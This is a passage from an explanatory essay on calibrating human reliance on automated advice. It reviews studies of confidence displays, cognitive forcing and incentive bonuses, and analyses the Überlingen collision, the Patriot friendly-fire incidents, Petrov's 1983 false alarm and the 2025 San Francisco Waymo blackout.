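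The objection is a good reason to test a display on each new task before relying on it, but correction is still possible. A site manager could test two displays on loads whose balance is known and weight the errors by their severity. The weights can change which display is better. If the differences in the visual puzzles were real, showing probabilities would be better when accepting wrong advice is the more serious error. Showing explanations would be better if rejecting right advice were at least 1.7 times as serious as accepting wrong advice.

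People may also use probabilities less well than a simple rule does. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been under a rule that chose the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. They did not test the rule on new participants, so its advantage might be smaller in practice.

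### Comparing the confidence of both parties

An AI's confidence is little help in deciding whether to follow it unless the person also knows how likely they are to be right themselves. Most people are poor judges of their own accuracy in a given case.

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) presents a way for software to estimate a person's chance of being right on a given case. Each participant first made decisions on a small sample of cases. The software derived rules that reproduced these decisions, and the participant corrected any that seemed wrong. The software then applied the rules to past cases similar to the current one. Its estimate was the share of those cases that the rules got right.

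In a study of 293 people, the researchers tested three ways of using the comparison between the person's and the AI's chances of being right. One displayed both chances. The other two changed how the AI presented its advice, to encourage people to follow it when the AI was more likely to be right and to think independently when they themselves were. All three led to more appropriate trust than using the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong, and improved the team's performance.

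The approach is harder to apply where few past cases have known answers. The two indirect methods also exploit people's tendency to stick with the first answer they see. If the software's estimate of a person is wrong, these methods steer the person towards the worse answer without the person being told.

### Cues only when reliance looks wrong

A display that is always on adds to the user's workload, and people may stop noticing it. Some systems show a cue only when a person seems to trust the machine too much or too little. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025), a study from HRL Laboratories, describes two earlier examples. In 2020, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada found that cues triggered by signs of over-trust or under-trust improved team performance. In 2023, Yosuke Fukuchi and Yamada described a system that predicts whether a person will rely on the machine with and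 without a cue, and shows the cue only if it is likely to help. The system avoided over-reliance and under-reliance with fewer cues.

The HRL study tested an image classifier that asks for help. A separate network estimated how likely the classifier's label was to be right, and in the first of two rounds the classifier asked for help when this estimate fell below a threshold. The threshold started at 50%, fell by five points whenever the person ignored a request, and rose by five whenever the person stepped in without one. Reported trust was about 40% higher and team performance about 5% higher than with a classifier that used its ordinary, less informative confidence figure, although both classifiers were right 80% of the time.

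There were only eight participants in each round, all recruited from the company's own laboratories. The increase in trust is not evidence of better calibration either, since more trust in an equally accurate classifier is an improvement only if people trusted it too little before. The rule for the threshold has a further problem, because it responds to what the person does and not to whether that was right. Someone who ignored ten requests in a row would bring the threshold down to zero, and the classifier would then stop asking however unsure it was. (In the second round, the researchers replaced the rule with a model that predicted whether the person would help.)

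### Disclosing limitations

Designers can also tell people in advance where a system fails. Ventura and colleagues gave participants one of five introductions to an AI that assessed skin lesions. The first had no examples, the second showed confident predictions, the third showed unconfident predictions, and the fourth showed one of each. The fifth also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction. Everyone then judged 15 cases, each with a score for how likely the lesion was to be cancerous, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that influenced it.

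The choice of examples made little difference. Disclosing the weakness affected how closely people's judgements of individual cases matched the AI's performance, but not consistently. Compared with the introduction without examples, disclosure made a significant difference on three of six benchmarks for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. A standard trust questionnaire showed no effect after the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences between the groups.

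The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, compared with about 3% for the introductions. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with a system matters more than what people hear about it beforehand. The 31% figure probably overstates the effect of experience, because the AI performed better on some sets than on others, so even someone who gave every case the same rating would appear better calibrated on some sets. The sets explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

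A general warning also leaves the user to work out when it applies. Telling a rigger that the crane's camera often misjudges loads in glare would be more useful than saying that the camera sometimes makes mistakes, because the rigger can see the glare.

### Requiring an answer before showing advice

Another correction is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other *cognitive forcing* designs, which make people think before accepting advice. The designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective ones worst, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject them.

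Answering first can cause the opposite problem, under-reliance on correct advice. In part of Gor and colleagues' tournaments, each team gave its own answer, saw those of two AI teammates, then gave a final one. Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to gain from a correct suggestion, and an AI misled them in 1.7%. But when the team's first answer was wrong and one of the AIs agreed with it, the rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5%. All the teams answered first, so the tournaments cannot show what would have happened if they had seen the advice from the start.

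The same limitation affects much of the research, because measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected this first answer. If answering first reduces over-reliance, these studies probably underestimate how often people over-rely on machines that show their advice immediately.

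### Feedback

Experience may not calibrate trust if people never learn which advice was right. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, in which participants never saw the true diagnoses, though attempts to model this directly did not give reliable results. In the quiz tournaments, where players could see which answers were right, teams' share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% as they gained experience. Feedback could explain the difference, but the tournaments had no group without feedback, and the teams also had time to get used to the game and to choose better AI teammates.

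In another part of the game, an AI teammate could answer without consulting the humans, and a wrong answer could lose points. Teams could prevent this by muting the AI. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active, and those eight gained 79% of what perfect foresight would have allowed. However, 73% of the decisions to mute came later than ideal, when the AI might already have lost points.

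Feedback from a machine's mistakes during real use corrects over-trust only after the machine has done some damage. That is acceptable in a quiz but not when a crane could drop a load. A site manager could instead let riggers practise on recorded lifts, including a realistic share of failures, and show them the outcome of each lift.

### When checking is not worth the effort

All these corrections assume that people misjudge the machine or pay too little attention. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that people may rely too much on a machine even if they know exactly how good it is, because thinking for themselves takes effort.

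Suppose a right decision gains G, a wrong one loses L, and working out the answer alone takes effort worth e. The machine is right with probability m and the person with probability h. Accepting the machine's answer is worth mG − (1 − m)L, while working alone is worth hG − (1 − h)L − e. A rational person therefore accepts the machine's answer when

m ≥ h − e/(G + L).

With G = 1, L = 1 and e = 0.5, the last term is 0.25, so someone who is right 90% of the time would accept answers from a machine that is right 65% of the time. With L = 99, the term is 0.005, so effort hardly matters.

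Here G and L are the gain and loss to the person who decides. If the company loses 99 from a mistake but the employee loses only 1, the employee has reason to accept answers that the company would want checked. Better displays or training would not change that incentive. But if checking takes real effort and little is at stake, accepting a slightly less accurate answer may be best for everyone, so not all over-reliance in this sense needs correcting.

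Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus B for people who work out the right answer themselves. The condition for accepting the machine's answer becomes

m ≥ h + (Bh − e)/(G + L),

and the effect of effort disappears when B = e/h. In the example, this is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

They tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw an AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the picture themselves. One group earned £0.06 for every right answer. A second group earned £0.03 for every right answer, plus a flat bonus of £0.03 for each picture they solved correctly themselves. A third earned £0.03 for every right answer, plus a targeted bonus of £0.06 for each picture they solved correctly themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum possible earnings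 were the same in each group.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the small differences in accuracy are statistically significant, but their weighted test seems to treat the data as coming from far more than 60 people per group. The targeted bonus and no bonus differ by 0.09 standard deviations, which chance could normally produce easily in groups of this size.

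The bonuses also had side effects. Some participants chose to solve a picture only to collect the bonus and then entered the AI's answer, especially with the flat bonus. Even on pictures where the AI was better than people, the targeted bonus reduced the share of AI answers that people openly accepted, from 73% without a bonus to 52%. This did not visibly reduce accuracy on those pictures, perhaps because many people copied the AI's answer anyway. The share of openly accepted answers was therefore a poor measure of how much people relied on the AI.

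The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental workload. Multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures gives about 15.4 right and 8.2 wrong answers per person with the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 right and 9.1 wrong without a bonus. By this rough calculation, the targeted bonus is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good.

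### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

The measures and corrections all assume that someone can eventually tell which answer was right. Benk and Sokol object that this is often impossible outside small-world problems. They add that a machine may change what its user wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice. For example, a person who asks an AI for help choosing a career may come away with different priorities, and it is then unclear whether the advice should be judged by the old priorities or the new ones.

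Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which a machine can help. It can recommend one of the available options, help to choose a method for deciding, or help to work out the goals and alternatives. Research on trust calibration mostly concerns recommendations, and only whether the person should accept them. But relying on a machine's advice is just one method of deciding. A person can also follow a fixed rule, proceed in small steps or wait for more information.

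Benk and Sokol correctly argue that even a more precise measure, such as the one by Guo and colleagues, works only when the payoffs and possible outcomes are already settled. The same limit applies to relative AI reliance and to the gap that Henrique and Santos measure. Raees and Papangelis raise a similar problem with AI systems that write text, whose output often isn't simply right or wrong.

Calibration is still necessary despite this objection. Anyone who considers relying on a machine's advice needs some idea of how good the advice is, even if the problem is open-ended. Many such problems also contain narrower questions with checkable answers. Benk and Sokol's alternative is still only an outline. They propose judging decisions by how well the process reflected the person's goals, but they do not offer a way to measure this, and they concede that people find it hard to call a decision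 good when it ended badly.

A site manager can use both approaches. Once the crew have discussed the alternatives, chosen the lift and agreed on the stakes, the manager can measure how well they rely on the crane by the losses their decisions cause. Trust ratings may help explain those losses, but raising or lowering the ratings should not be the goal.

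## How joint tasks have broken down

The rigger's payoffs are given, but the people in real joint tasks had to judge theirs, sometimes in less than a minute. The four cases below involve the same kind of decision as the lift. In one, an officer refused to act on a false alarm, and the outcome was good. In the other three, people died or emergency crews lost time.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet from Moscow and a Boeing cargo jet from Bergamo collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

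Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without help from the ground. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic and, if the danger remains, issues a *resolution advisory* to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one advises a climb and the other a descent. The air traffic controller in Zurich could also order a change of height, but his equipment did not show him the advisories.

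| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend; TCAS tells its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
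| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display, and the controller's instruction to descend seemed to settle how to respond. When a copilot pointed out that TCAS had issued an advisory to climb, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU found that the crew did not take into account that the Boeing was very probably receiving the opposite advisory. The Boeing's captain, briefly alone at the controls, followed his advisory correctly.

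The controller was working alone at two workstations. He was also guiding a third aircraft towards an airport he could not reach by telephone. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning that would have alerted him to the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. When he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the third aircraft.

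Each crew's descent was safe only if the other crew used the same rule. The table shows what would have happened under each combination.

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing waits for the controller and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | Safe | Probably safe, with a smaller gap |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Collision | No collision |

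EUROCONTROL's simulations support the first "safe", and the BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The remaining "safe" is a rough estimate based on the usual climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, which would have put the Tupolev several hundred feet above a Boeing that stayed level.

The table suggests that climbing was the better choice for the Tupolev whichever rule the Boeing's crew used. But the Tupolev's crew would have had to work this out within seconds and then disobey a controller whose competence they had no particular reason to doubt. A better estimate of his reliability would not have helped them much, because they needed to predict what the Boeing's crew would do.

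The written rules made this harder. The international procedures left the choice of action to the pilot's judgement. The Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the basic means of avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. Clearer guidance had existed since 1997, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, circulated training objectives that told pilots to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) reprints these objectives, which warn that a crew that does not respond to an advisory restricts the other aircraft's options and makes that aircraft's system less effective than if the crew's own aircraft had no such system.

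In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two large airliners nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction conflicted with a collision-avoidance advisory and a crew manoeuvred against the advisory. The investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was already in preparation when the Überlingen collision happened, opens with another case in which a controller's instruction contradicted an advisory.

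In August 2002, ICAO wrote to its member states asking them to make sure that crews followed advisories. It then strengthened the procedures, as its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains. Under the new wording, pilots must follow an advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Without making TCAS any more accurate, this gave each crew good reason to expect that the other would follow its advisory and would expect the same in return, which is close to common p-belief.

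Under the rule, the controller still learned of an advisory only when a crew reported it by radio, and at Überlingen he missed the report. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send advisories to controllers automatically. TCAS could reverse its advisories if a crew went the wrong way, but the conditions for a reversal were not met while the two aircraft descended at nearly the same height. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, a modification that engineers had already developed would have produced a reversal and kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing's crew obeyed it.

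### Patriot missile batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. A Patriot battery uses radar and software to detect and classify incoming aircraft and missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, the software shows its classifications to the battery's operators as icons on a screen. It classified one of the aircraft, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. It classified the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

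The battery crews had to decide whether to act on these classifications, and the pilots had to rely on the crews not to fire. The crews were also at risk from friendly aircraft. In a third incident reported by the U.S. Army, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Department of Defense, the attackers had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

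The Patriot system exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft, which should have given its crew a separate check on the software. But the Defense Science Board found that this identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links with other radars were also weak, so a battery could be almost isolated on the battlefield, and its crew might have little information except the icon on its screen.

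#### Why the crews trusted the software

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the crews' over-trust to decisions others had made years earlier. Hawley worked for the Army Research Laboratory, whose staff studied the incidents at a senior commander's request. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and information about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures.

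The training taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. Official inquiries criticised it for relying on rote drills, and the Army often assigned inexperienced people to key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that reported that officers had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined.

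Nobody had told the operators when the software was likely to be wrong, so they had little chance to match their trust to its reliability. It would be unfair to treat their over-trust as individual carelessness.

#### What the numbers show

US batteries fired in 11 engagements, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. By the rigger's rule, firing when the target is hostile 82% of the time is justified if shooting down a friendly aircraft is less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. A ballistic missile can kill many people, so a commander might accept those odds if no better evidence were available.

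But the 82% leaves out any false classifications that crews rejected, so it does not measure how reliable the classifications were. It is also an average over very different targets. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. Misclassifying one flight in about 4,600 would therefore have produced as many false targets as real ones. A designer who expected a heavy missile attack could reasonably have made the system largely automatic, but the Board found that design a poor match for the war the crews fought.

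#### The price of waiting

In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The ministry reported that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have killed the crew while they waited.

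Suppose crews are about to fire at 100 targets, of which 18 are friendly aircraft and the rest are enemy missiles. Waiting 20 seconds would prevent 80% of the mistaken shots but let 2% of the missiles through. That would save about 14 aircraft and let through one or two missiles, so waiting is worthwhile unless a missed missile is more than about nine times as bad as a lost aircraft. Apart from the 18%, these figures are invented, and for a fast ballistic missile even a short delay could be much worse. Crews trained always to engage early had little reason to consider whether waiting was worth the risk.

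The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. More control helps only if operators can see something the software has missed. Hawley recommends training crews to a higher level of expertise as well as changing their role.

### The Soviet early-warning alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow that received the satellite data. He had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He reported that it was false, and no missiles arrived.

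There is much less evidence than for Überlingen because the Soviet authorities published no investigation report. The incident became widely known only in the 1990s, through the recollections of Petrov's former superior, General Yuri Votintsev, and interviews with Petrov himself. Both confirmed the alarm and Petrov's report that it was false. The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile launches.

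Petrov explained his reasons in interviews years later. He said that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars also showed no missiles, although they could not have detected any until some minutes after launch. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had a funny feeling in his gut. In 2013, the BBC reported that he put the odds at 50–50 and had never been certain that the alarm was false. His memory of the decision may have changed over 30 years, so it is hard to know how much each reason mattered that night.

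Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single source. Russia had an interest in presenting its system as safe, but Petrov's report was one step in a longer process. A false report could still have been very dangerous, since American missiles would have taken only about half an hour to arrive and Soviet leaders would have had to decide in minutes.

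The case shows why even a good alarm is not enough to act on when the event is rare and the loss from a mistaken response is enormous. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and the satellites would detect every attack but also raise a false alarm one night in 1,000. Only about 1% of alarms would then be real attacks. Suppose also that the ground radars would detect 95% of attacks and had a one in 1,000 chance of a false detection, independently of the satellites' errors.

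| Evidence | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | 1% |
| Satellite alarm, and radars detect nothing | 0.05% |
| Satellite alarm, and radars agree | 90% |
| Satellite alarm, radars agree, and so does a third source as good as the radars | 99.99% |

If launching by mistake were 99 times as bad as failing to answer a real attack, launching would require 99% confidence. Two agreeing sources would not provide that much confidence, but three would. Waiting for the radars was therefore far more useful than thinking further about the satellite alarm. These figures are also invented, and they depend heavily on the sources being independent.

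Petrov knew how many missiles to expect in a real attack, information that a detector of individual launches did not use. His success therefore does not show that people are generally better than machines at judging alarms. If his confidence was no higher than 50%, he was also partly lucky. The most accurate report might have been that the alarm was probably false but the radars still had to confirm this.

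### The San Francisco blackout, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. They can do this on their own but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that the choice is safe.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after a power outage, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the outage. But the outage also caused a spike in the cars' requests for confirmation. The backlog delayed some responses, and waiting cars added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to pull over, then returned them to their depots in groups.

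San Francisco's supervisors, the city's elected legislators, held a hearing on the blackout on 2 March 2026. According to the summary by the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

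The two accounts are compatible because Waymo counted successful crossings and the city counted stalled vehicles. A car could cross several dark intersections and then stall at the next one, so the figures cannot be combined into a failure rate.

Each car was waiting for a remote worker's decision, while other drivers and emergency crews depended on the car to keep moving. A mistaken crossing could have caused a crash, so asking was reasonable when a worker could answer within seconds. But the requests shared a cause and arrived together, as requests from 100 cranes would in a gust. The cars do not seem to have taken the growing queue into account when deciding whether to ask. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was adapting them to its larger fleet.

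A car's behaviour while it waits also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, distinguishes vehicles that keep moving safely or stop somewhere suitable from those that pause in a traffic lane. He suggests further causes of the jams, which he labels as speculation. The cars may have rejected the remote workers' advice, or Waymo may have managed the queue poorly. Some cars were blocking others, so workers may have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

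#### What Waymo changed

Waymo apologised at the hearing and said its cars now receive more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It said it had also increased training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline and introduced a system to handle the most urgent problems first. City officials said firefighters and police should not have to remove stalled cars, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged this.

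Information about the outage could make the cars' own decisions more reliable, and fewer requests would shorten the queue, but people would also check fewer crossings. The published accounts do not report how often remote workers catch the cars' mistakes, so it is unclear whether the change is worthwhile. At the hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

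### Comparing the failures

| Case | Who depended on whom | Time available | What went wrong | What helped or could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Each crew on the other crew | Under a minute | The crews followed different rules | One rule that every crew expects the others to follow |
| Patriot | Battery crews on software | About a minute for the Tornado | Crews acted on false classifications | A working check on the software |
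| Soviet alarm | Commanders on an officer, and the officer on satellites | Minutes | The satellites reported launches that never happened | Evidence from another source |
| San Francisco | Cars on remote workers | Seconds before a waiting car could block traffic | Too many cars waited at once | A safe way to continue or stop without an answer |

Only the Patriot incidents are clear examples of over-trust in a machine. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew followed a person's instruction and ignored a machine's correct one. In San Francisco, cars waited for human input when they could often have crossed safely without it. Raising or lowering trust in all machines would have prevented some of these failures and made others more likely.

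After the collision, ICAO took discretion away from pilots, while after the Patriot incidents the Defense Science Board wanted to give operators more. Both recommendations make sense given who had the better information. The two TCAS units could coordinate within moments, but neither crew could see the other's advisory, so a crew that used its own judgement was likely to disrupt a plan that already worked. The Patriot software, however, was making errors that a well-trained operator with a working identification system might have caught.

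The cases also differ in how risky it was to hold off acting. The two aircraft would have collided if neither had changed course or height, because they were on crossing paths at almost the same height. For the Patriot crews, waiting was dangerous if the target was a missile and valuable if it was not. Petrov's superiors could expect better evidence within minutes. Stopping was probably the safest choice for a single car in San Francisco, but it became harmful when hundreds stopped together.

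### What accident reports leave out

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which makes the decisive clues easier to see. The copilot's remark that TCAS was telling them to climb stands out in the Tupolev transcript, but in the cockpit it competed for the crew's attention with a controller's urgent instructions and a search for the other aircraft, all within about half a minute. Similarly, Hawley writes that the Army's situation before the Patriot incidents made them "almost inevitable". But there were only two such incidents in about 41,000 flights, so few people could have predicted them with confidence, even if the weaknesses were already known.

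Accident reports also cover few cases in which reliance worked. A EUROCONTROL bulletin (2007) describes two airliners whose crews received TCAS advisories that contradicted the controller's instructions. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart. Such events rarely become widely known. The nine Patriot engagements against enemy missiles get less attention than the two mistakes, although those crews had the same kind of training and the same reasons to trust the software. Selection can also favor successes. Petrov became famous because he was right, though an officer who had dismissed a real attack for the same reasons would have looked reckless.

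Accidents can show how a joint decision fails, but not how often. Two accidents in which crews obeyed a controller instead of TCAS do not show how risky that choice usually is, because the reports do not include how many other crews did the same and landed safely. The case for ICAO's rule rests mainly on how the advisories work together and on simulations of what would have happened. To estimate the risk, an airline or a crane operator would also have to record ordinary encounters, including those in which somebody relied on a machine and nothing went wrong.
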